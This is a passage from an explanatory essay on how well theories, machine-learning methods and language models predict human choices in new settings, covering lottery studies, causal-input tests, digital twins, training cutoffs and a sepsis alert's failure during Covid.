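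The algorithms may have had little room to improve on the economic theories. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure called completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a naive forecast that a theory achieves. If the naive forecast has an error of 10, the best possible forecast 6, and the theory 6.4, the theory achieves 3.6 of a possible 4 points of improvement, so its completeness is 90%. Even the best possible forecast has some error because people give different answers to the same lottery. Liang lists several studies in which economic theories were nearly complete, including some on lotteries with two and three prizes. Those studies mostly used a flexible algorithm to estimate the best possible error, so an algorithm with more data might still detect patterns the theories miss.

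Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on one pool and tested it on another, for every pairing of the 44. Transfer error is a model's error in a setting other than the one it was fitted to. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so the researchers also calculated a normalised transfer error, dividing the transfer error by the smallest error that any of the compared methods could achieve if fitted to the test pool itself. Suppose a forest trained on French answers is typically off by $12 in Brazil, and the best method would still be off by $4 after fitting to the Brazilian answers. The forest's normalised transfer error is then 3. The lowest possible value, 1, is hard to reach because the best method is fitted to the same answers it is scored on.

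The table gives the results. The last column compares a method's error after transfer with its error after retraining on the test pool.

| Method | Average error within a pool (forest = 1) | Normalised transfer error, 5th to 95th percentile | Error relative to retraining, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.82 |
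| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | About 1 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 5.29 |

In the easiest pairings, all four methods did about as well as possible. They differed in the hard ones, where the algorithms could have five or six times the achievable error. The 95th percentile of error was about $16 for prospect theory and $31 for the forest. The forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairings, but rarely by much, and in the worst pairing its error was almost 33 times prospect theory's.

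Expected utility theory had the largest errors within pools and the smallest upper limit across them. It has only one number to fit, so it can't capture many of a particular group's peculiarities. Flexibility doesn't fully explain the algorithms' trouble, though. Andrews and colleagues point out that prospect theory is also flexible enough to imitate a wide range of answers to two-prize lotteries.

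The percentile ranges also work as forecasts. The team proved that if a 45th pool comes from the same source as the other 44, a method's error in moving from a random earlier pool to the new one will fall within its range at least 81% of the time. A policy change would usually violate the assumption of a common source. The team's example is Daniel McFadden's 1974 forecast of demand for BART, then San Francisco's new rail system. Planners would need a collection of earlier before-and-after cases to guarantee a range for the error of such a forecast, and few have one.

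### New people or new lotteries

The theories' advantage nearly disappeared when the lotteries stayed the same. In 29 of the 30 pools in the cross-country paper, participants had priced the same 27 lotteries, and in the other they had priced 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test using only these pools, the ranges of transfer error for the theories and the algorithms were indistinguishable. The normalised ranges still differed a little, but much less than before.

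Moving to another country while keeping the lotteries fixed is mechanism change, because people there value the same lottery differently. If people price the coin toss at $3 in one country and $4 in another, prospect theory and a forest trained in the first country will both predict $3 in the second and be a dollar off. Moving to unfamiliar lotteries is input shift, and there prospect theory can use the tastes estimated from the coin toss to price a lottery between $10 and $20. Prospect theory therefore helps when the situation is new but people's tastes are the same, and not when their tastes change.

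The team checked this by predicting the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's for each pairing, using only facts about the lotteries, not how people had answered. Their predictions had 70% less squared error than always guessing the average ratio. The most useful single fact was whether the prizes varied in the training pool. Three pools used the same pair of prizes throughout and changed only the odds. After training on one of those, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times after training on any other pool.

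The algorithms improve with more varied training data. The forest's range shrank considerably with three training pools instead of one, but the forest still did worse than prospect theory.

Tuning the algorithms in the usual way, by testing settings on held-back answers from the training pool, gave worse results in other pools than leaving the settings at their defaults.

The results in the table probably understate the problem with unfamiliar lotteries. Of the 1,892 ways to pair a training pool with a different test pool, 870 draw both from the cross-country paper, where the lotteries hardly change between pools. The theories' lead in the remaining pairings must be larger than in the combined figures.

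### Giving an algorithm a theory to start from

Researchers have tried to get both advantages by combining a theory with an algorithm. Several use a theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes as one of the most successful attempts to fit many known quirks of choice into a single model. BEAST values a gamble by adding a best estimate of its average payout to the results of a mental sampling process with four behavioural tendencies, one of which is pessimism. For instance, somebody considering the coin toss might imagine a few tosses, with tails coming up more often than is reasonable. BEAST does not use prospect theory's weighting of probabilities.

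Ori Plonsky and colleagues, in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), gave a learning algorithm BEAST's prediction for each choice as an extra input. Their hybrid, BEAST-GB, uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees and trains each one on the errors left by the earlier ones. The algorithm can then mainly learn where BEAST is wrong, without also having to learn from the data that people prefer more money to less.

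In one test, Plonsky and colleagues trained hybrids on 182 choice problems from a prediction competition and used them to predict choices in 48 others. They scored each hybrid by its equivalent number of observations, which is how many people's choices one would have to observe in a problem before their average predicted the next person's choice as well as the model did. The hybrid with BEAST as its only psychological input scored 16.75, so it predicted choices in an unseen problem about as well as the average choice of 17 people who had faced that problem. Because the 48 problems came from the same competition as the 182, this test is weaker evidence about new settings than the test across 44 pools.

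The team also tried replacing BEAST with prospect theory and two other theories. They advise anyone with limited data to start from a theory that describes behaviour well, because better theories are likely to produce better hybrids. However, they add that tree-based algorithms can make good use of a theory with large errors, as long as it separates cases that turn out differently. For example, if a theory always puts the chance of a risky choice 20 percentage points too high, the algorithm can learn the correction.

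Another way to combine the two is to use the theory to generate training data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) used BEAST to label 20,000 artificial choices and trained models on those before training them on real ones. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* applied the same idea to the prices of financial options. It trained a neural network first on the output of an economic model and then on market data, and the network substantially outperformed both the economic model and methods that relied on data alone. A network trained this way can learn the theory's mistakes, as weather models trained on simulated storms can, and there are no real data to correct those mistakes for a kind of choice that nobody has yet faced.

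Without a theory, an algorithm may learn the peculiarities of one dataset. Thomas and colleagues reported in 2024 that neural networks trained on one dataset of human choices predicted another poorly. They suspected that participants in the larger dataset, who took part online, had chosen more haphazardly than those in the laboratory. If so, much of the problem was mechanism change, and a theory fitted to the online choices would probably have predicted the laboratory choices poorly too.

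### When causal inputs did not help

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether predictors for new settings should use only the causes of the outcome and ignore variables that are merely correlated with it, as the lottery results might suggest. They used 16 tasks based on tables of data about people, such as predicting who is unemployed, who votes and who has diabetes. Each task had a natural change of setting. For diabetes, the models learned from people of some races and then predicted the diagnosis for people of other races.

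Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by hand after consulting research, government sources and a doctor. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected it. For diabetes, these inputs included education and past smoking. A broader "arguably causal" group added inputs such as obesity and diet, which might both affect diabetes and be affected by it. Some inputs, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes. They then trained a range of standard algorithms on each group and on all the inputs together.

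In all 16 tasks, models that used all available inputs were more accurate than models restricted to causes, in both the old and new settings. Models given the broader set of causal inputs also did better than those given the strict set. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new settings. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy between settings as the models that used all inputs. Special-purpose methods that look for stable causal relationships typically did no better than ordinary algorithms using the hand-picked causes.

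This is partly expected, because the causal models had much less information. In two hospital tasks, the strict causal group contained 5 of the 7,491 available inputs. But the result also held for childhood lead exposure, where the group contained 5 of 7. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory behind causal prediction, but they conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these. They say its supporters should produce real datasets where it works.

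The theory itself promises only that a causal predictor will have the smallest error in the worst case. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate the difference with artificial data from the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal input, r is a set of non-causal inputs, and s is 1 in the training data. The model with all the inputs predicted better when s was also 1 in the test data, but the model with only x predicted better when s was −1, which reversed the link between r and y.

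The errors between these extremes can be calculated for a simple case with a single r, where a and b are 1 and x, r and the noise are independent with a variance of 1. The model with both inputs has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the model with only x has 1 + s². At s = 1 these are 1 and 2, and at s = −1 they are 5 and 2. They are equal at s = 0.5, so the model with both inputs has the lower error until the link between r and y has lost half its strength. Calling r non-causal is odd here because the equation adds it directly to y, but the arithmetic would be the same if a hidden cause produced the correlation. Nastl and Hardt found in their own simulations that causal inputs predict better only after a strong shift.

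An updated CV is one such input. A firm that uses it to predict resignations in another branch will probably do better than one that ignores it. But if the personnel department orders all employees to update their CVs, an updated CV no longer helps identify who is likely to resign.

Machlanski and colleagues also re-examined three of the 16 tasks where the causal models had done especially badly. Many of the inputs labelled causal had the least stable links to the outcome. These included race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulties with sight for public health insurance. Many of the non-causal inputs hardly changed between settings. They attribute this to wrong labels or to unmeasured factors that influenced the outcome. For example, being born in a particular place may affect a person's pay differently depending on where they now live.

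This explains the result well, but it doesn't justify the advice to use only causes. Careful researchers consulted experts before choosing the labels, and someone building a predictor would have had no better ones. Checking which links were stable also requires data from the new setting, which nobody has before an unprecedented event.

Finding the right inputs automatically is no easier. In theory, a forecaster needs only the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects, a set statisticians call the Markov boundary. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) found that the true boundary can improve predictions but that estimated boundaries rarely do. One of the three estimation methods it tested finished only 9.4% of the 80-variable problems within the computing budget, and none of the 100-variable problems. Another, given 200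 variables, missed about half of those in the true boundary. The true boundary helped most in problems larger than these methods could handle.

### Choosing inputs and knowing the mechanism

Nastl and Hardt's results are compatible with those of Andrews and colleagues, because the two groups varied different things. In the lottery study, every method had the same inputs, the prizes and the odds, all of which were causes of the answer. The methods made different assumptions about how those causes combine. In the study of 16 tasks, the models used the same kinds of algorithm but had different inputs. None contained a theory of how education affects diabetes.

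Removing non-causal inputs would not have helped the forest that priced a lottery between $10 and $20 at $3, because it had none. It needed a rule connecting one lottery to another. A causal model includes a list of causes, but predicting the effect of a new situation also requires knowing how those causes combine. For example, a manager whose colleague has a good outside offer may know that offers, pay and family all matter to the colleague, but must also judge whether this offer outweighs the rest.

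The settings also differed in how far the models had to extrapolate. Data on thousands of people's education and smoking habits already contain most combinations that occur in another group, so a model trained on them seldom has to extrapolate far, whereas a forest trained on a single pair of prizes constantly does. The evidence therefore favours a structured theory, provided it is roughly right, when the training data do not cover the new inputs. A flexible algorithm with plenty of inputs is usually better when the new cases are mostly mixtures of familiar ones.

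Economists have an unusually good theory of small gambles, refined over decades of experiments. A manager's theory of why people leave is much rougher and could easily predict less accurately across settings than expected utility theory does with lotteries.

### What a gamble leaves out

In a lottery experiment, the participant and the forecaster both know the prizes and the odds. A manager rarely knows the equivalent facts about a colleague, such as whether she has a job offer this week. Lottery experiments therefore show how well a theory predicts choices from known beliefs and wants, but not how well anyone can find out what another person believes and wants.

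Participants also answer the question they are asked, in the units provided. If one of them announced mid-session that she was going home, the experimenters would probably record a dropout and exclude her from the analysis. Her announcement would be the part of the session most like "I have resigned", but the methods above would not predict it. They predict the price of a lottery and are scored on how close they come to the average price across many participants. This scoring treats differences between people as unavoidable error, whereas a manager cares about what one person does on one day.

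The 16 tasks are closer to ordinary life, but each involves a choice between outcomes that already occur in the training data. Changing the setting introduces new people but no new outcomes. A classifier trained only on employees who stayed would have no category for leaving, whichever inputs it used. Nobody in these studies removed an outcome from the training data to test whether a model could still predict it, as researchers did with strong cyclones.

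More detailed records might not solve the problem either. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used data from a long-running study of American families, with over 15,000 variables covering children from birth to age nine. Researchers had chosen the questions because they thought the answers mattered, yet models trained on the answers predicted hundreds of life outcomes poorly. Either the models failed to capture relationships in the data, or the answers contained too little information about the children's later lives. A better theory could help with the first problem, but the second would have required asking the children different questions or asking them again more recently.

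The colleague's announcement is also a sentence, which neither a price nor a yes-or-no label can represent. A predictor of what people will say must be able to produce sentences, including ones the person has never used.

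## Language models used to predict people

A language model can predict a colleague's actual words, including words she has never used. Researchers disagree about what such a model has learned from its training text. Some think it only continues patterns in words. Others argue that predicting text well requires working out what the writer believes and wants, so a good enough language model must contain something like a belief-desire model.

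The first view has an obvious basis, since developers train these models mainly on text, without access to the writers' mental states, and the basic training task is to predict the next word. It is hard to imagine a person making some of the resulting mistakes. For example, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) quotes a version of GPT-3 that wrote that someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them when they were a child.

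Andreas still defends a limited version of the second view. He gave the same model a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first and added that this is wrong, so its output kept Pat's beliefs separate from the facts.

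His explanation is that each document has an author who usually holds consistent beliefs while writing it. If an author has started listing evidence that rutabagas are sentient, predicting the rest of the sentence requires some idea of what else such a person would believe.

Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of an artificial encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believed a set of statements A, another believed a set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten statements by a single author, and the training data didn't identify the author. A simple readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for A articles, 89% of its output was what an A author would write.

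Both sides can accept this result, since the network found a pattern in the words and the pattern was the author's set of beliefs. But none of these authors ever changes their mind. Suppose A and B are the same size and don't overlap. After nine statements from A, the chance that the author believes both sets is 1 in 513, and the chance that the tenth statement comes from B is about 0.1%. If it does come from B, the author must have believed both sets all along. Training on this encyclopedia would not teach a network that an author might have come to believe B after the ninth statement.

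Real training text contains people who change their minds and people who resign. The colleague's resignation is only locally new, so a language model could forecast it from similar events elsewhere, as weather models did with the Dubai storm. Someone still has to tell the model about her lost promotion, and the model has to give that enough weight against 400 uneventful answers. The theorem that robust learners need causal models doesn't show which language models can do this, so researchers have to test them on new cases.

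### Why "choose between 6 and 9" fits only one game

One way to predict people with a language model is to tell it what kind of person to imitate and then describe the situation. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong. In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another. Suppose eight people with $20 each give 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 dollars. A model told "you randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" will match these offers closely. It will also pass the usual test on held-back data, because offers held back from the same game also lie between 6 and 9.

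The instruction makes no sense in a $5 game, because nobody can give away $6. The instruction "you are self-interested but fair" could produce the same offers in the $20 game and still produce sensible offers of $1 or $2 in the $5 game, because it describes a motive that could have produced the answers rather than the answers themselves. Nobody could tell the two instructions apart using only data from the $20 game, just as nobody could tell a rule that always predicts "no news" from a thoughtful manager using only the manager's log.

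Manning and Horton therefore use only instructions based on a theory of behaviour, fit them to one game and test them on a different one. They start with a game that the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

A player who doesn't think about the opponent will ask for 20. One who expects the opponent to do that will ask for 19, one who expects 19 will ask for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. Of the 108 students who played, 62% asked for 17 or 18. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 attempts.

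Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker," and found the mixture that best matched the students. That instruction got 47% of the weight. They measured the mismatch with the KL divergence, the extra average penalty under the logarithmic score for using the model's probabilities instead of the true frequencies. The divergence fell from 2.7 for plain GPT-4o to 0.3 for the mixture.

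They then tried the same mixture on two variants of the game with different payoffs, in which the students had tended to ask for more. The divergence was 0.15 in one variant and 0.28 in the other, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for plain GPT-4o.

For comparison, the researchers fitted three sets of instructions that had nothing to do with strategy. One set named historical figures, with a best mixture that was 89% Julius Caesar, and another used Myers-Briggs personality types. Neither fitted even the original game well. The third set consisted of instructions to always pick a particular number. It matched the original game perfectly, because the researchers could weight each instruction by the share of students who chose its number. All three sets did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants.

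The level-k mixture also predicted choices in four new games, in which 955 people recruited online picked numbers from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7. An instruction to always pick 17 is useless in these games because 17 is outside both ranges. The mixture's divergence from the human choices was 53% to 73% lower than plain GPT-4o's.

### A sample from 883,320 games

Four games are a small sample, and researchers could choose ones that suit their method. Manning and Horton dealt with this by defining a large family of games in advance. They varied the lowest and highest numbers allowed, the guaranteed payment, and the size and conditions of the bonus. In some games both players receive the bonus if the sum of their numbers is even, and in others a player receives it only by choosing a number far enough above the other's. The combinations gave 883,320 games, nearly all of which had probably never appeared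 in print.

The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. To predict their choices, they used the level-k mixture they had built months earlier from the 108 students' choices. In the average game, the mixture gave 1.54 times as much probability to what people chose as plain GPT-4o did. It gave 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, an established theory in which each player responds to a mixture of less sophisticated players.

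These improvements are useful but modest. They would raise a 10% forecast for a choice that someone then makes to 15.4%, which lowers the logarithmic penalty by about 0.43. By comparison, choosing between the two reference classes for the colleague changed her estimated weekly chance of resigning eightfold.

The random draw lets the researchers estimate how well the mixture would do across the whole family, including games nobody played. Andrews and colleagues used similar reasoning to forecast errors in a new pool of lottery answers. The estimate doesn't extend beyond the family. Manning and Horton say that without a correct causal model, no statistical procedure can guarantee accuracy in arbitrary new settings. Both have a financial interest in the company Expected Parrot, which hosts the agents from the study, but they registered their experiments in advance.

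They suggest that such agents may be less exposed to the Lucas critique than older economic models, because a language model can read about a new policy and work out how people might respond to it. This is plausible for the part of the critique about incentives. When the rules of the game change, the level-k agents take into account the new payoffs, which are missing from a table of past choices.

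The mixture is less convincing when groups of people differ. The weights on its ten instructions came from one group of students and stayed fixed. The online participants played the 1-to-10 version differently from the students, choosing 8 most often, while the students' favourite was equivalent to 7. Players with fixed levels of reasoning would have made equivalent choices in both versions. In two of the new games, the mixture still predicted the online participants better than the students' own choices did, so either some of its errors happened to point in the right direction or the model captured something about the new setting. The weights can't be updated for a new group without data on that group.

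### One person in a new game

Manning and Horton predict how a crowd will divide between choices, but a manager needs to predict what one person will do. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) try to do this by giving a language model a "type vector", a short list of traits, each scored from 1 to 5, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". Five traits give 3,125 possible vectors, and the researchers recorded what GPT-4.1 chose under each one in ten roles from classic economic games.

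Their data came mostly from classrooms. In one test, they left out one game at a time for people who had played at least five roles. They found the vector that best matched each person's choices in the other games, then used it to predict that person's choice in the omitted game. They compared these predictions with those of a demanding benchmark, a set of boosted decision trees trained on how other people had played that game.

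The type vectors' average error was 1.11 times the benchmark's, ranging from 0.94 to 1.24 times across the ten games. Predicting with a randomly selected person's choice gave 1.43 times the benchmark's error, and guessing at random from the allowed range gave 1.73 times.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers picked the best number of traits for each game after seeing the results, which a forecaster facing a new game could not do. They also say in a footnote that the left-out games may appear in the model's training text, as many accounts of classic games surely do. GPT-4.1 had probably learned how people usually play a dictator game before it received a type vector.

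A randomly selected person is also a weak comparison. If choices followed a bell curve, always guessing the middle choice would have an error about 0.71 times that of a randomly selected choice. That would be about 1.01 times the benchmark's error, slightly better than the type vectors. A forecaster would already need to know the middle choice to guess it, so it is an achievement that the type vectors come close to this accuracy without data from the game. But their accuracy may come more from the model's information about the game than from the vector's information about the person. Researchers could test this by giving each person someone else's vector and measuring how much worse the predictions get.

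Jackson and colleagues also fitted people's choices using invented traits such as "Amount of milk in coffee". Even one of these improved the fit over a model with no traits, simply because changing its score made the model's choices vary. A trait that improves the fit may therefore not describe the person's real motive, although the economic traits did considerably better than the invented ones once the vectors had two or more entries. With five traits or fewer, about a quarter of the 1,734 people had no vector that matched their choices to within 10% of the range on average.

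### A model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is a more ambitious attempt to predict human choices. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built it by further training Meta's Llama model on choices people made in psychology experiments, and published it in *Nature* in 2025. They tested it on participants left out of the training data and on experiments with new cover stories, altered structures or unfamiliar topics.

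These tests differ greatly in how novel they are. When a participant is left out of the training data for a familiar experiment, only the person is new, since the model has learned from other people facing the same choices. A new cover story changes the wording, but the structure of the choice may be familiar. An unfamiliar topic is a harder test, but the participant still follows instructions and picks from the options given.

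As with the $20 game, a model may correctly predict how additional people respond in the same setup without having learned why they respond that way. Tests that change the structure of the setup are better evidence that it has, and tests by other researchers on new studies are better still.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tried Centaur in such a setting, as the starting point for imitating particular people, and it did worse than GPT. They suggest that the underlying Llama model may be weaker, that the way they presented the information may not have suited Centaur, or that the task may have been too different from its training data. The last explanation would matter most, because a model that had captured human choice in general should also work on studies unlike those it was trained on. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is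 a reason for caution about Centaur's range but doesn't refute the *Nature* results.

### Imitating 1,784 particular people

The imitations in that study are called digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that is given a large amount of information about one person and told to answer as that person would. Peng and colleagues used people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and much else. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers, which came to about 128,000 characters.

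The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. A manager would want to make similar predictions from a log of past answers, but the answers used here were far more informative than "fine, busy".

The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which is high if people who give higher answers tend to have twins that give higher answers.

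| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The personal information raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that had none, and did not measurably raise it over a model given facts such as age, sex and income. It improved the correlation more, though at 0.197 the correlation was still low. The two measures can differ because a twin's predictions may rank people correctly even when the predicted answers are wrong. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second set of predictions shows who will give the higher answer.

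The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information (a distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate (0.252). Peng and colleagues describe the general model as a starting assumption and the personal data as evidence that should revise it. The twins revised it too little. This partly answers the question of how training weighs a person's own record against everyone else's, since here it gave the general record too much weight.

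*AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on Scimex, describes the related problem of stereotyping, in which a woman's digital twin may answer as an average woman would rather than as she does. The twins' answers were closer to answers based on 14 demographic facts than to the real people's answers.

On questions with correct answers, the language models also tended to answer perfectly where people made mistakes. A belief-desire model fails in the same way when its user assumes that everyone else has the same information. A manager who knows that a competitor is hiring may expect a colleague to apply, even though the colleague hasn't heard about it.

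People often stay with whatever option is already selected, which psychologists call the default effect. In the study, the twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the twins were probably reproducing published results from their training text. Testing them only on famous experiments would therefore have made them look better at predicting people than they were.

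The researchers also tried other settings and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

### Better information and a newer model

Results for a stronger model are more encouraging. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and economic games. In the latest revision of the study, the researchers gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to predict answers they had withheld from it.

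On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model was right 60.4% of the time when it had only demographic facts, hardly better than the 59.3% achieved by giving everyone the most common answer. With both the interview and the other survey answers, it was right 72.8% of the time. Its answers then agreed more often with the real person's than with those the same model gave without any personal information (64%). Peng and colleagues had found the reverse with their twins.

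The improvement probably has several causes. The model is much newer, and interviews contain details that questionnaires miss. The answers may also have been easier to infer from the information provided. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with others or with the interview questions, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work without having learned anything about how that person answers surveys.

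Adding the interview and surveys to the demographic facts did not improve predictions in the economic games. The average error was 0.27 of the range with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so their choices were fairly stable. The model tended to choose what would earn the most money, even when it had two hours of evidence about a person who might choose differently. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money is at stake.

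For their type vectors, Jackson and colleagues used people's choices in other games rather than their descriptions of themselves. Choices in one game may predict choices in the next better than self-descriptions do. Likewise, the manager could learn more from the colleague's past decisions about job offers than from a long conversation with her about her values.

### People who have changed

Nearly all these tests present a new situation but assume the person stays the same. Jackson and colleagues give each person a single type vector, which they use for every game. The level-k mixture has fixed weights, and a digital twin imitates the person as they were when they filled in the earlier questionnaires. Because the tests use new combinations in familiar domains, they are informative about input shift, but they seldom show whether a model can predict someone whose aims or beliefs have changed.

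A model can have this problem and still score well, as Park and colleagues' data show. When participants answered the same survey questions again after two weeks, 79.5% of their answers matched. A program that simply repeated each person's first answer would have been right about 79.5% of the second answers, a higher share than any of the models predicted correctly for the first answers. But it would have been wrong about every answer that changed. Many of those changes were probably noise, such as a hesitant respondent picking the neighbouring option, but the program would also miss anyone who had really changed their mind.

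Experiments with a treatment come closer to testing a changed situation because they show how people respond when one thing is different. Participants and their simulations took part in five such experiments. The simulations with full information ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and actual sizes, although five effects is a very small sample. But the predicted effects were typically 4.9 times the actual size. A firm that used such a simulation to choose between two retention schemes might pick the better one but badly misjudge how many people would stay.

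A direct test would follow people over time. Researchers could interview a thousand employees, wait a year, and then tell a language model what had happened to each of them, such as a lost promotion or an offer from another firm. The model would then predict who resigned and what they said about it. If 15% left within the year, there would be about 150 resignations to score. Researchers should compare the forecasts with those of a program that repeats each person's earlier answers, and with the resignation rate among people who had the same experience. Beating the program would show that the model can use new information about a person, and beating the resignation rate would show that it can use what is particular to that person.

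### News from after the training text ends

A language model's training text ends on a particular date, but people keep using the model for months or years afterwards. Users can then tell it about true events that look very unlikely given the training text. A model that gives too much weight to that text may treat these reports as mistakes or jokes. This is the second of the four errors in the resignation example.

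The more time has passed, the more believable a surprise should be. Suppose a model's information about the colleague ends two years ago, when her chance of resigning in a given week was 0.25%. If that chance stayed the same, there is now a 23% chance that she has left. A model that treats the end of its training text as the present would instead start from about 0.25%.

Suppose a user then writes that she has resigned, and that people are 20 times as likely to write this when it is true as when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the 23% should rise to 86%, while the 0.25% would rise to only about 5%. Both calculations use the same weekly rate, and the second is wrong only because it leaves out the two years.

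Models that can search the web may find evidence that makes a poor starting estimate much less important. If a search finds an advertisement for the colleague's job, and such an advertisement is 100 times as likely if she has left, the 5% rises to 83%. The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, but online they often aren't. Ten websites that repeat one report should count for little more than a single report.

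Search gives a model new text but usually doesn't change its training. The model still has to give the search results enough weight, and the digital twins show that general training can outweigh a great deal of specific information, at least when the task is to imitate someone. The model also has to apply the new fact to related questions. Otherwise it may correctly report that the colleague has resigned, then fall back on the old record and suggest putting her on next year's project.

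Search also finds only what someone has written down where the model can access it. An election result is online within minutes. But on the morning of the 401st meeting, the colleague may have told only her new employer that she is leaving, and the manager will find out before the news appears in any search results.

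## Prediction systems in use when circumstances changed

The conditions a prediction model depends on can change while people are relying on it, which tests the model in a way nobody planned. Two of the best-documented examples come from the Covid pandemic of 2020 and the months before new US tariffs in 2025.

### A sepsis alert in April 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital software company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score from each patient's records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. It had learned which entries in a record tend to go with sepsis, such as fever.

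Then Covid brought in patients who had fevers for a different reason. Suppose 20 of 100 feverish patients have bacterial sepsis, and another 100 feverish patients arrive with Covid, two of whom also have bacterial sepsis. Now 22 of the 200 patients, or 11%, have sepsis. A model that still uses the old 20% rate will predict 40 cases.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off that April because of spurious alerts. They write that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. For a model that uses fever but has no information about the virus, this is mechanism change. Because a new cause of fever makes fever a weaker sign of every other cause, a doctor could have predicted the direction of the change without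 having seen a Covid patient, but would have needed data to predict its size.

Nurses noticed the problem first and complained of too many alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI paused the alerts between three and four weeks after the first Covid patient arrived. The committee's chair co-wrote the letter, so the account comes partly from the people who made the decision.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether complaints about sepsis alerts matched the number of alerts, comparing a week shortly before the first Covid case with a week three weeks after it. Alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

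These figures don't measure accuracy, so they don't establish that the model got worse. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. If all the missing patients had been people without alerts, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14% with no extra alerts. The drop in patients doesn't explain the 410 extra alerts a day, but some of those may have been correct, since more than a quarter of the Covid patients in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because it set off procedures designed for bacterial sepsis.

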